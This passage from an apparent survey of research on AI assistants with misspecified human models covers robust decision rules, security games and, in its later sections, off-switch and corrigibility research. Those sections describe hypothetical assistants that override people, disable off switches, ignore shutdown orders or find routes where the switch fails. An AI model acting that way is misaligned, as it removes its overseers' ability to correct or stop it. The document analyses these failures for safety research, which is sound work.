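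*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) builds such a check into the update. It uses the Boltzmann parameter β to measure how well the robot's model currently predicts a person, regardless of how rational the person is. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. When the person does what the model predicts, high values become more probable and the predictions narrow; otherwise, low values become more probable and the predictions spread out.

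This can happen within a few steps. Suppose that, in the robot's model, one direction is worth 1 point more to a pedestrian than another, and the robot is 99% sure that β is 3 rather than 0.1. Each step in the worse direction is ten times as likely if β is 0.1. After three such steps, the robot is 9% sure that β is 3.

A long record of good predictions would slow this down. If the robot started with even odds and saw 50 steps in the expected direction, it would then need 13 surprising ones to return to even odds. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities slightly towards equality after each step, which gradually reduces the weight of old observations.

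They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. Some people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance from them. Drones with β fixed at 0.05 or at 10 came closer to people and took longer to reach their goal. When people walked to a destination missing from the drone's model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, updating β did no harm.

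The people were recorded in advance, so they couldn't react to the drone. The planner also estimated the collision risk for a whole flight as the risk at its most dangerous moment. This is too optimistic, though the planner continually replanned as new observations came in. Like the reachability method of Bansal and colleagues, the approach makes a robot more careful around unfamiliar behaviour but doesn't explain that behaviour.

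The check also misses people who make predictable mistakes. Suppose someone prefers layout B but always clicks the first option, which is A. The assistant assumes that one layout is worth 0.5 more to them than the other and that β is either 1 or 5, and it starts with equal probability on all four combinations of preference and β. After ten clicks on A, it assigns 98% probability to the person preferring A and having a β of 5. A stronger habit makes the person look more reliable, which makes the assistant more confident in a false conclusion.

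### Corrections that no goal explains

A robot can use the same idea to detect when it doesn't understand what someone wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down so that it carries a cup closer to the table. The robot can represent several things the person might care about, but distance from the table isn't one of them. An ordinary Bayesian robot would choose whichever known goal best explained the push and change its behaviour to suit.

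Bobu and colleagues have the robot update its beliefs about the goal and β together. If no goal on the robot's list explains the push well, low values of β become more probable under every goal. The robot then learns little about the goal from the push, and it can take the low β as a sign that its list is incomplete. The researchers applied the method to demonstrations and physical corrections for a seven-joint robot arm, using only a few possible task features.

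They point out that a robot may still mistake the pursuit of an unknown goal for a slightly noisy pursuit of a known one. Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm towards the table, which also moves it away from a laptop. If the robot considers avoiding the laptop as a possible goal, but not staying close to the table, it will confidently infer the wrong goal. This becomes more likely as the robot considers more goals, because one of them will usually fit a single correction. Only varied corrections can reveal that no single goal the robot considers fits them all.

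### Richer hypotheses

A designer can also give the assistant more hypotheses. In the example with a true probability of 0.55, suppose the assistant also considers a follow probability of 0.5. After 100 observations, the expected log odds correspond to odds of nearly five million to one in favour of 0.5 over 0.8. The assistant then values the suggestion at 2.5 and correctly makes the fix.

However, the new hypothesis causes an error when the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.66. The assistant now settles on 0.5 and makes the fix when it should make the suggestion. The largest possible loss still falls from 1.5 to 0.9 points. A fine grid of probabilities would reduce the loss further but would only cover people whose follow probability stays the same.

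Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a richer model of how people demonstrate tasks. They replace the single β with a separate β for each feature of the task:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the demonstration, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attend to it. Someone carrying coffee past a laptop may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop (θᵢ is near zero), or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop (βᵢ is near zero). As with a single β, only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so they look the same in both cases.

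Their robot therefore tells the person which features it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. To identify these features, it measures how much each one varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator either did or did not attend to it. Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. They report that such questions helped the robot recover what people wanted significantly better than random questions or passive observation did.

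The robot doesn't ask about a feature that hardly varies, because it assumes the person chose its value deliberately. This method therefore also mistakes a consistent constraint or habit for a preference. For example, if someone always passes ten centimetres from the laptop because the table is crowded, the robot will treat that distance as a deliberate choice. It can't ask about a feature that is missing from its list either. A longer list would help, but each added feature doubles the number of combinations the robot has to compare.

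### Learning from results instead of a model

An assistant that can see how much its help was worth doesn't need hypotheses about the person. In the example with a true probability of 0.55, it could average the value of its past suggestions. It would need about 400 suggestions before the average was typically two standard errors below the 4 points from the fix. The Bayesian assistant became nearly certain after 100 because it assumed much more, some of it falsely.

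Ananthakrishnan and colleagues develop this approach for assistance games that repeat over T rounds. Their assistant keeps a separate learning rule for each action the person can take. After each round, it updates the rule for the action it saw, using the reward that followed. The rules give recent results enough weight for the assistant to adapt if the person occasionally changes how they signal what they want.

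Together, the person and the assistant are guaranteed to earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal through actions which policy the assistant should use, the shortfall grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving the average takes only about four times as many rounds. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 1 − 1/e in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

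The guarantee requires the person to use their past preferences to compute a plan for both players with a prescribed algorithm, carry out their own half, and seldom change the plan. It also requires that their preferences not change in response to what the assistant does. These requirements amount to a human model that is much less realistic than the Boltzmann model.

If each player has five possible actions and the unstated constant in the T^(3/4) bound is 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the two have played more than a trillion rounds. Learning may be much faster in practice, but the paper includes no experiments.

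The assistant's half of the method is more useful because it doesn't rely on the person following the algorithm. The assistant can learn which response to each of the person's actions has earned the most reward, as long as the best responses don't change too often. But it has to observe the reward after every round. An assistant that edits documents would have to ask the user how much each edit was worth, or rely on a substitute such as whether the user kept it.

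## Choosing between worst case, average and regret

If eight of ten testers follow the suggestion correctly, the assistant's designer has a best estimate of 0.8 for the follow probability p, with a 95% range from 0.49 to 0.94. Worst-case planning uses only the range, while averaging uses only the best estimate. The two methods give different answers here, so the designer has to choose a decision rule as well as a human model.

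The suggestion is worth 15p − 5, which is between 2.35 and 9.1 over the range. The safe fix is always worth 4.

| Measure | Suggestion | Safe fix | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case value | 2.35 | 4 | Fix |
| Average value | 7 | 4 | Suggestion |
| Largest regret | 1.65 | 5.1 | Suggestion |

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The suggestion's regret is largest at p = 0.49, where the fix would have been worth 1.65 more. The fix's regret is largest at p = 0.94, where the suggestion would have been worth 5.1 more. Regret grows at the same rate on both sides of the break-even point of 0.6, so minimax regret favours the suggestion whenever the middle of the range is above 0.6, as it is here. Like the worst-case rule, also called maxmin, it does not use the estimate of 0.8.

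The assistant can lower its largest expected regret further by choosing randomly between the suggestion and the fix. If it makes the suggestion with probability q, its expected regret is 1.65q at the bottom of the range and 5.1(1 − q) at the top. Both are about 1.25 when q is about 0.76, but the average falls from 7 to 6.3. The lower regret also holds only in expectation. Someone who gets help once can still lose 1.65 if they receive the suggestion, or 5.1 if they receive the fix.

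Randomising between two options never raises the average value above that of the better one. It doesn't help maxmin here either, because the fix is equally good for everyone. It does help maxmin when different options fail with different people, as with the users described earlier, who understood only words or only diagrams.

### The case for each rule

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the standard defence of maxmin in 1989. It fits a well-known betting puzzle. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and they feel the same about black. No single probability explains this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn.

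Gilboa and Schmeidler listed conditions that reasonable preferences might meet. Two of them do most of the work:

- If someone prefers option f to option g, they still do after mixing each with the same certain payoff in the same proportion.
- If someone finds f and g equally good, they find a mixture of the two at least as good as either.

These conditions, together with some more routine ones, hold exactly when a person acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged every option by its lowest expected utility across that set.

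The theorem doesn't determine which set a designer should use. An assistant whose set contains only p = 0.8 meets all the conditions and maximises the average. So the axioms allow caution but don't require it, and they give no special status to a 95% interval.

Bayesians usually reply that a set with no weights discards information. After eight successes in ten, a p of 0.8 is much more plausible than a p of 0.49, but the maxmin choice depends only on 0.49. If the assistant describes its uncertainty about p with a Beta(8, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.8, the probability that p is below 0.6 is only 7%. Maxmin gives up 3 points on average to avoid an unlikely loss that never exceeds 1.65 within the range.

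A defender of maxmin can answer that the weights may be wrong. The 7% rests on the assumption that future users will behave like the ten testers, which nothing in the data supports. A prior that excludes the truth can also produce great confidence in a false conclusion, as Berk's theorem shows. This reply is fair, but it also applies to the range, which the designer derived from the same ten people.

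Minimax regret is a less cautious form of robustness than worst-case planning. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) objects that worst-case planning can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one. Regret includes missed opportunities as well as bad outcomes, and excludes losses that no assistant could have prevented. However, computing it requires the best possible policy for every person in the set, so Rigter approximates the minimax-regret policy. Rigter also corrects a claim in an earlier version of the work that the method was exact under certain assumptions.

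Regret also depends on options the assistant would never choose. Suppose the assistant can also offer a slow walkthrough, whose value falls linearly from 8 at p = 0.49 to 2 at p = 0.94. The largest regret rises to 8 − 2.35 = 5.65 for the suggestion, stays at 5.1 for the fix, and is 7.1 for the walkthrough. If the assistant has to pick one option without randomising, it now switches from the suggestion to the fix, even though it rejects the walkthrough. Under maxmin or averaging, adding an option that the assistant rejects never changes its choice among the others.

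None of these arguments establishes whose attitude to risk should count. Rigter describes an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few, and a milder one with slightly worse results for most patients but less risk. The best solution may be to let each patient choose. An assistant could similarly ask whether a user prefers safe fixes or bolder suggestions. Where it can't ask, averaging seems the better default for mistakes that waste a few minutes, and regret is a reasonable substitute if the designer distrusts the weights. The case for maxmin is much stronger when a mistake could cause irreversible harm.

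### Counting only the bad cases, or aiming for a target

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. With the same Beta distribution for p, the suggestion has these values:

| Share of cases that count | Value of the suggestion | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 5% | 2.5 | Fix |
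| Worst 10% | 3.3 | Fix |
| Worst 20% | 4.2 | Suggestion |
| Worst 50% | 5.6 | Suggestion |
| All | 7.0 | Suggestion |

The choice changes at about 18%. Unlike maxmin, CVaR accounts for how likely the bad cases are, so adding one extremely unlikely type of person barely changes it.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) applied this rule to learning from demonstrations in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their assistant has a probability distribution over what the demonstrator wants, and chooses the policy that maximises

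λ · (average value) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the assistant maximises average value, and at 0 it considers only the bad tail. The formula also works with performance relative to the demonstrator in place of value.

This protects people whose goals the assistant considers unlikely but possible. It doesn't protect someone whose goals the assistant has almost ruled out because its human model is wrong. If the assumed reliability β is too high, for example, a single mistake by that person can make their true reward function too improbable to affect even the worst 5%.

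CVaR can also cover the uncertainty that remains when p is known. The table deals with uncertainty about p, which more data would reduce, but even if p were certainly 0.8, any one suggestion could still go wrong. Rigter calls the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric, and notes that the usual robust MDP guards only against epistemic uncertainty. If p is 0.8 and the assistant applies CVaR to the outcomes themselves, the worst 20% are all misreadings, worth −5. The assistant then makes the suggestion only if it averages over more than the worst half of the outcomes. A designer using CVaR therefore has to decide whether the bad cases are values of p or outcomes, as well as how many of them to count.

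In robust satisficing, the assistant instead picks the option that still reaches a target under the largest error in the nominal model. The best-known version is Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory. If the target is 5 points, the fix can't reach it, but the suggestion does as long as p is at least 0.67, which allows an error of 0.13. If the target is 4 or less, the fix always reaches it, so the assistant picks the fix. The designer needs neither an ambiguity set nor a prior, but the assistant's choice depends on the target. The rule also measures errors from the nominal model, so it's of little use if that model is far from the truth.

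### When nobody could help the worst person

Maxmin gives no guidance if the set includes someone whom the assistant can't help at all. Every policy then has the same worst case, even if some policies help everyone else much more than others do.

The best-effort rule of Abate and colleagues breaks ties between options with the same worst case. In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for each step in a good state and has two ways of getting there. The second is always twice as likely to work as the first, but it's possible that neither works. Both are then worth zero, so maxmin ranks them equally. If the first works half the time and the second always does, they are worth 4.5 and 6.2 with γ = 0.9. The best-effort rule picks the second because it is never worse and sometimes better.

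Abate and colleagues prove that if the opponent chooses separately in each state, at least one policy with the best worst case is also best-effort. If only one policy has the best worst case, it must be best-effort. When several tie, the planner can compare how quickly their values rise as conditions improve from the worst case. This comparison added less than 10% to the running time in their gridworlds with linked uncertainty between actions.

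Regret avoids the problem differently, because if nobody can help a person, every policy has zero regret with them and they don't affect the choice. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compares worst-case score and regret for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each agent trains against a worst-case prior, the distribution over partners that makes its average score as low as possible. Training gradually gives more weight to partners with whom the agent scores badly, or has high regret, and the agent practises with the new mixture.

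If this prior can be any distribution, the guarantee is the same as for maxmin, because the prior can put all its weight on the worst partner. A worst-case prior is a compromise only if the designer limits it, for example to distributions close to a best guess.

They first tested this in three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 4 points each per round, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent trained with nine fixed strategies:

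| Training rule | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxmin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Equal weight on all partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

Each rule did best on the measure it optimized. The maxmin agent's worst partner always defected, so training concentrated on that partner and the agent never learned how to respond to cooperation. As a result, its largest regret was 9 points. The minimax regret agent scored less than a point below the maxmin agent in the worst case and avoided most of that regret.

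In a harder test, two cooks had to deliver tomato soup without getting in each other's way, and each soup earned 20 points. With unseen partners, the worst score was 66.0 for maxmin, 65.1 for minimax regret and 33.6 for equal weights. Maxmin also had the highest average, at 195.7, compared with 172.2 for minimax regret and 151.4 for equal weights.

Some of maxmin's success probably comes from better training rather than from the decision rule. Even with the partners used in training, maxmin averaged 266.9 and equal weights 209.7. Equal weighting directly maximises that average, so it would have scored at least as high as maxmin if training had found the best policy. More practice with difficult partners apparently helped the maxmin agent learn. The partners were also trained programs rather than people, so the test doesn't show how well either rule prepares an agent for human habits.

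The paper's guarantee for unseen partners is weak. The worst score can fall by up to half of ε · T² · (largest reward per step), where ε measures how different the new partners are and T is the number of steps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, with ε = 0.5, that limit is 11.25 points, even though the worst score was only 3 to begin with and scores can't go below zero. Maxmin's worst score in the test stayed at 3.00.

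### Robust plans against fitted models in security games

The longest-running comparison of robust plans with fitted human models is in security games. A defender chooses the probability of guarding each of several targets, and an attacker sees these probabilities and chooses where to strike. In one version, researchers modeled the targets on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, gave the defender three guards, and had volunteers play the attacker.

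Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested their methods on 218 people. The usual plan relied on attackers being perfectly rational, so an attacker who made a slightly inferior choice could do the defender great harm. The robust plan, COBRA, prepared for the choice that would hurt the defender most among those within 2.5 points of the attacker's best. It could also allow for attackers who believed that the guards were spread more evenly than they were.

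In one set of payoffs, with the guarding probabilities revealed, a version of COBRA lost an average of 0.33 points per game, compared with 2.19 for the usual plan. In the two sets of payoffs where an attacker's deviations could do the most harm, this version also did significantly better than pure maxmin when attackers could observe the guards. But in a third set, with the probabilities revealed, the plan that assumed perfect rationality did significantly better than all the others, and COBRA overtook it only after the researchers changed COBRA's settings.

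In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, compared a robust plan with a fitted human model. Their method, MATCH, requires that if an attacker makes an inferior choice,

defender's loss ≤ k · attacker's loss

With k = 0 this gives the same guarantee as maxmin, and with a large k it amounts to assuming perfect rationality. The researchers used k = 1 throughout, so if an attacker gives up half a point by choosing the second-best gate, the defender loses at most half a point as a result. The competing plan used quantal response, which has the same formula as the Boltzmann model, with a reliability parameter that earlier researchers had estimated from data.

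The study had 363 participants. Over 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6. The fitted model predicted people poorly, and a statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 cases. The researchers then took 15 of the 42 sets where MATCH had done better, fitted the reliability parameter separately for each, and recruited 41 people to play again. MATCH still did significantly better in eight, with no significant difference in the other seven. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so no single value described people across games. Because the 15 sets all came from those where MATCH had already done better, this result is weaker evidence for MATCH than the main one.

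A better model reversed the outcome a year later. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the exponential formula but replaced expected value with a simple weighted sum:

−9.85 · (chance of a guard) + 0.37 · (reward) + 0.15 · (penalty)

This model adds up the chance of a guard, the reward and the penalty (a negative number), each multiplied by a weight, whereas a perfectly rational attacker would multiply the payoffs by their probabilities. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters people as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The researchers learned the weights from 33 people playing ten games. The new model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of the 100 earlier cases, compared with 8% for quantal response.

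They then ran new contests with 547 people and 22 sets of payoffs:

| Contest | Robust plan better | No significant difference | Fitted model better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers, 8 targets | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Security intelligence experts, 8 targets | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Online workers, 8 targets, improved robust plan | 3 | 14 | 5 |

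The fitted model performed reasonably well with the experts, even though its weights came from online workers. In the last row, MATCH used the same weighted sum to measure the attacker's loss and chose k using the new model, and most of the fitted model's advantage disappeared. So the quality of the human model mattered more than whether the plan was robust, and a robust plan also benefited from a better model.

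These experiments are limited evidence about assistance because the people in them were opponents. The defender knew the attackers' payoffs, so the games didn't test inference about what people want. An attacker also has no reason to make their intentions clear, whereas someone who wants help can explain or correct a misunderstanding.

MATCH would lose its protection in an assistance game. If both players share one reward, any loss to the person is an equal loss to the assistant, so the limit with k = 1 always holds and MATCH would plan for a perfectly rational person. An assistant would need a smaller k or a separate model of how people misjudge their own reward. These experiments did not test either option with people who wanted help.

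Each of these games was also independent of the others. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises existing models for ignoring how attackers adapt after past successes and failures. An assistant faces the same problem when its users' habits change.

### Help that is never worse than no help

A designer might demand that help never leave people worse off, wherever the truth lies in the set. In the running example, the suggestion meets this demand relative to the fix only if the whole range is at or above 0.6. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study this demand for a person who can combine their own forecast with an AI's. The uncertainty is about the AI's signal rather than the human model. The person knows how the two forecasts vary together, but not how closely the AI's forecast follows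 the truth.

If the person did know this, any new information in the AI's forecast would help. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of a gain from adding some positive multiple of the AI's forecast to their own only if

γ < δ · v

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. The more the person and the AI make the same mistakes, the more accurate the AI or the less accurate the person has to be for the condition to hold. This result assumes normally distributed errors and squared-error loss.

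For example, suppose the truth has a variance of 1, both forecasts have a variance of 0.5, v is 0.5 and δ is 0.4. If the errors are uncorrelated when δ takes its lowest value, the person can be sure of reducing their expected squared error by 16%. If the correlation is 0.5, the guaranteed reduction is 1.2%, and if the correlation is above about 0.69, there is no guaranteed reduction.

Byun and Wilder measured these correlations for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, language models from 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963. Statistically recalibrating the human forecasts reduced their squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and robustly combining them with the AI forecasts gave no measurable further gain.

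The correlation was only 0.216 for forecasts of 43 social science experiments, and the robust combination reduced squared error by about 3%. The researchers also tried prompts intended to make the AI's errors less like people's. Only one prompt, which told the model to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, made the correlation negative. With that prompt, the AI's own forecasts became less accurate, but the combination reduced error by about 6%.

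## Accepting correction when the model of the person is wrong

An assistant with a wrong model of a person can still do little harm if it lets the person stop it. But whether it does so depends partly on the same model, because the assistant has to interpret an order to stop, just as it interprets the person's other behaviour.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to a single decision. The assistant has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value U to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person either allow it or switch the assistant off. Switching the assistant off has a value of 0. Carrying out the plan at once represents any action that bypasses the person, such as disabling the off switch.

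Suppose the person allows every good plan and stops every bad one. Then proposing the plan is at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better if the assistant thinks the plan could be good or bad. This holds even if the assistant is very confident in its plan, because the person will stop the plan only when stopping it is better.

Real people make mistakes. Say the plan is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and the person misjudges it with probability e. Acting at once is worth 0.4. Deferring to the person is worth

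0.6 · (1 − e) · 2 − 0.4 · e · 2 = 1.2 − 2e

so it is better when e is below 0.4. That is also the assistant's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the assistant should defer to anyone who makes fewer mistakes than it does.

If the assistant believes e is 0.45 when it is really 0.1, it overrides the person and gets 0.4 instead of 1.0, a loss of 0.6. The opposite error loses only 0.1. As long as people do no worse than a coin toss, needless deference loses at most 0.2 here, while needless overriding can lose up to 0.8.

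Deferring is not always the safer mistake. If the plan had a 95% chance of being good, deferring to someone who decides by coin toss would reduce the expected payoff by 0.9, while overriding a perfect judge would reduce it by only 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

They also derive a formula for a person whose choices are noisy and an assistant whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

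σ² · (average slope) − |μ| · (chance of a correction)

The slope is how fast the person's chance of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value. A correction is any choice that goes against the assistant's best guess. When the assistant's belief about the plan's value has mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 1, deferring to a perfectly rational person gains 0.08, but deferring to a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 loses 0.13. If σ is 2, deferring to the same Boltzmann-rational person gains about 0.2, because the greater uncertainty about the plan makes up for the person being less reliable.

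### Which mistakes matter

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small amount of human error can be enough to end deference. An assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answers are always right, asking is worth 40.5 on average. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are wrong, Rob does better by booking without asking.

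At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book even after hearing her say no. The chance that she actually disliked the hotel would be 84%, but she would lose only 5 points on average if she did, and gain 45 if she didn't. Neth therefore distinguishes learning from deferring. An assistant that maximises expected value never loses by hearing a free answer, but deferring also removes the option to ignore it.

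The 1.2% limit depends on Neth's assumption that Alice is equally likely to err however much is at stake. If she is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she answers wrongly about 1.4% of the time, which is over the limit. Asking her is still worth 40.48, because nearly all her mistakes concern hotels she neither likes nor dislikes much. An assistant that knows how often someone errs, but not which decisions they get wrong, can therefore misjudge whether to defer.

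Caution about the person can also make an assistant less willing to defer. In the case with values of +2 and −2, suppose the assistant knows only that e is between 0.05 and 0.45. Deferring gets 0.3 in the worst case, so a worst-case planner acts at once and gets 0.4. Minimax regret favours deferring, which can fall short of the better choice by at most 0.1, while acting can fall short by 0.7. The worst-case planner would also defer if its ambiguity set included enough doubt about its own plan as well as the person's mistakes, for instance if the chance that the plan is good could be as low as 0.5.

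### Orders that the assistant cannot explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. The paper proves that the best possible assistant obeys every order only if the person always gives the best one. Otherwise, the assistant can do better by sometimes disobeying. The proof assumes that the assistant's model is correct, and the paper then examines what happens when it is wrong.

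In the simulations, each option had several features, and the person's reward was a weighted sum of them. An assistant that was missing some of the features obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An assistant that considered irrelevant features as well as the real ones obeyed too often, but it still did better than one that always obeyed, and it eventually learned to ignore the extra features.

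For example, suppose an assistant models an editor as caring only about length. It will judge either the shortest or the longest draft to be best, depending on which it predicts the editor prefers. If the editor asks for a medium-length draft because of its tone, the assistant won't comply, however often they repeat the order. If the model also included tone, the assistant could make sense of the order. Including an irrelevant feature such as font would only add another possible explanation, which further orders could rule out.

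A wrong value of β did not harm an assistant that chose the single set of weights that made the orders most probable, because the error again changed only the scale of the weights. The same error could change the decisions of an assistant that averaged over a prior, even though that assistant is the best one when the model is right. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that choosing a single set of weights may be better in practice.

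The simpler method also lets the assistant test for missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one individually. If too many are unexplained, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when none were.

Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the test can miss other errors. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) Suppose an assistant's software treats "save a copy" and "overwrite" as the same action. The assistant sees the person repeatedly choose this action, predicts their choices perfectly and passes the test. It then starts overwriting files. If the software confused shutting down with another action in the same way, the assistant could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

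### When the true goal is missing

Carey's main examples concern an error that no order can correct. A plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The person knows the plan's value and tells the assistant what to do. But in 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the assistant think the plan's possible values are 2 and 54.

The faulty assistant always carries out the plan, since in its model the plan beats the alternative either way. The average result, ignoring rare mistaken orders, is

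0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

so the person would be better off without the assistant. Adding an off switch changes nothing if the assistant decides for itself whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty model values the plan at 2 or more.

Carey then hard-codes the assistant to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe alternative and switch off any assistant that does something else, which raises the average to 0.9. But if a faulty assistant can find a route to its goal on which the switch doesn't work, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

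Two obvious patches to the reward function also fail. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes an assistant that works correctly shut down too, so nobody gets any help. The second gives the assistant a reward on shutdown equal to what it would have expected from continuing. The assistant then has no reason to resist once it reaches the switch, but it will still avoid reaching the switch for any small gain, such as reusing the switch's computing resources.

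These examples show that failure is possible, but not how common such errors are, and Carey chose the numbers to make the failure severe. Unlike the off-switch game, the examples separate whether an assistant is right about how often people give bad orders from whether it can represent what they want. Carey's faulty assistant is right that people seldom give bad orders, but it still ignores their orders because it can't represent what they want.

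### Changing the rules of the game

Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* keeps the assistant's model of the person correct but changes the game. (A "corrigible" assistant accepts correction.) The original game has one round, and the assistant loses nothing by asking. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the assistant has two possible plans. If the person rejects the first plan and orders a shutdown, the assistant does better by staying on and proposing the second. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", solves this problem, because an order to shut down then means that neither plan is any good.

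Human error is a harder problem, because people judge long, complicated plans less reliably than single actions. The assistant could ask about one small step at a time, but constant questions are tiring. If it takes that burden into account, it will act without asking when it is fairly sure of a step. In the case with a 95% chance of +2 and a 5% chance of −2, consulting someone who errs 1% of the time gains only 0.08, so even a slight interruption outweighs the gain.

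Freedman and Gleave's disobedient assistants mostly pause or look for more information, and seldom go ahead with the plan that the person rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest that corrigibility may "fail gracefully" and that researchers should treat it as a matter of degree. This is reasonable for an assistant with a correct model. But Carey's faulty assistant does exactly what the person told it not to do, so we can't rely on graceful failure for the errors that make an off switch most necessary.

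Even a perfectly rational person may not be able to rely on the off switch if the assistant knows things that they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the best joint strategy can then include the assistant avoiding shutdown, since the person may stop a good plan because they can't see why it is good. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their best possible payoff, but it can make the assistant defer less.

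### Broader priors and lasting uncertainty

One reply to Carey is that the assistant should consider more hypotheses. Suppose the faulty assistant assigns 1% probability to the correct sign, and people order a needless shutdown one time in 200. After a single order, its probability that the plan is worth −50 rises from 0.5% to about 50%. It now estimates that continuing is worth about −11, so it stops. A small prior probability is enough because the order is so unlikely under the faulty hypothesis.

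This works only for errors that someone thought to include. Carey argues that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so designers will rely on approximations, which can contain mistakes. One suggestion in the discussion of Freedman and Gleave's post is to keep the assistant uncertain about the human model as well as the person's goals. That would help an assistant that attributes too many orders to human error, but not the editor's assistant, whose list of goals is too short.

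An assistant that defers to a person because it is uncertain may also have no further reason to defer once it has learned all it can from them, a problem that Gleave, in a comment on the post, calls "fully updated deference". This may be fine if it has learned the truth, but as the earlier sections showed, an assistant can also become nearly certain of a false hypothesis. Gleave imagines one that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When they ask for chocolate, it concludes that they have a bias against admitting their real taste.

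The assistant may also have sources of information other than the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant might disable the switch, learn what the person wants in some other way, and only then decide whether the plan is good.

A designer could prevent the assistant from ever becoming fully certain. If its confidence in a plan never exceeds 95%, and the possible gain and loss are equal, it will always defer to people who err less than 5% of the time, provided that asking has no downside. But it will also ask when it has good reason to be sure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and artificially increasing that uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when there were more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether knowledge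 of what people value could produce priors that favour deferring.

In some cases, even lasting uncertainty isn't enough, because the person has no way to express what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* links this limit to incorrigibility.

### Learning from forced choices

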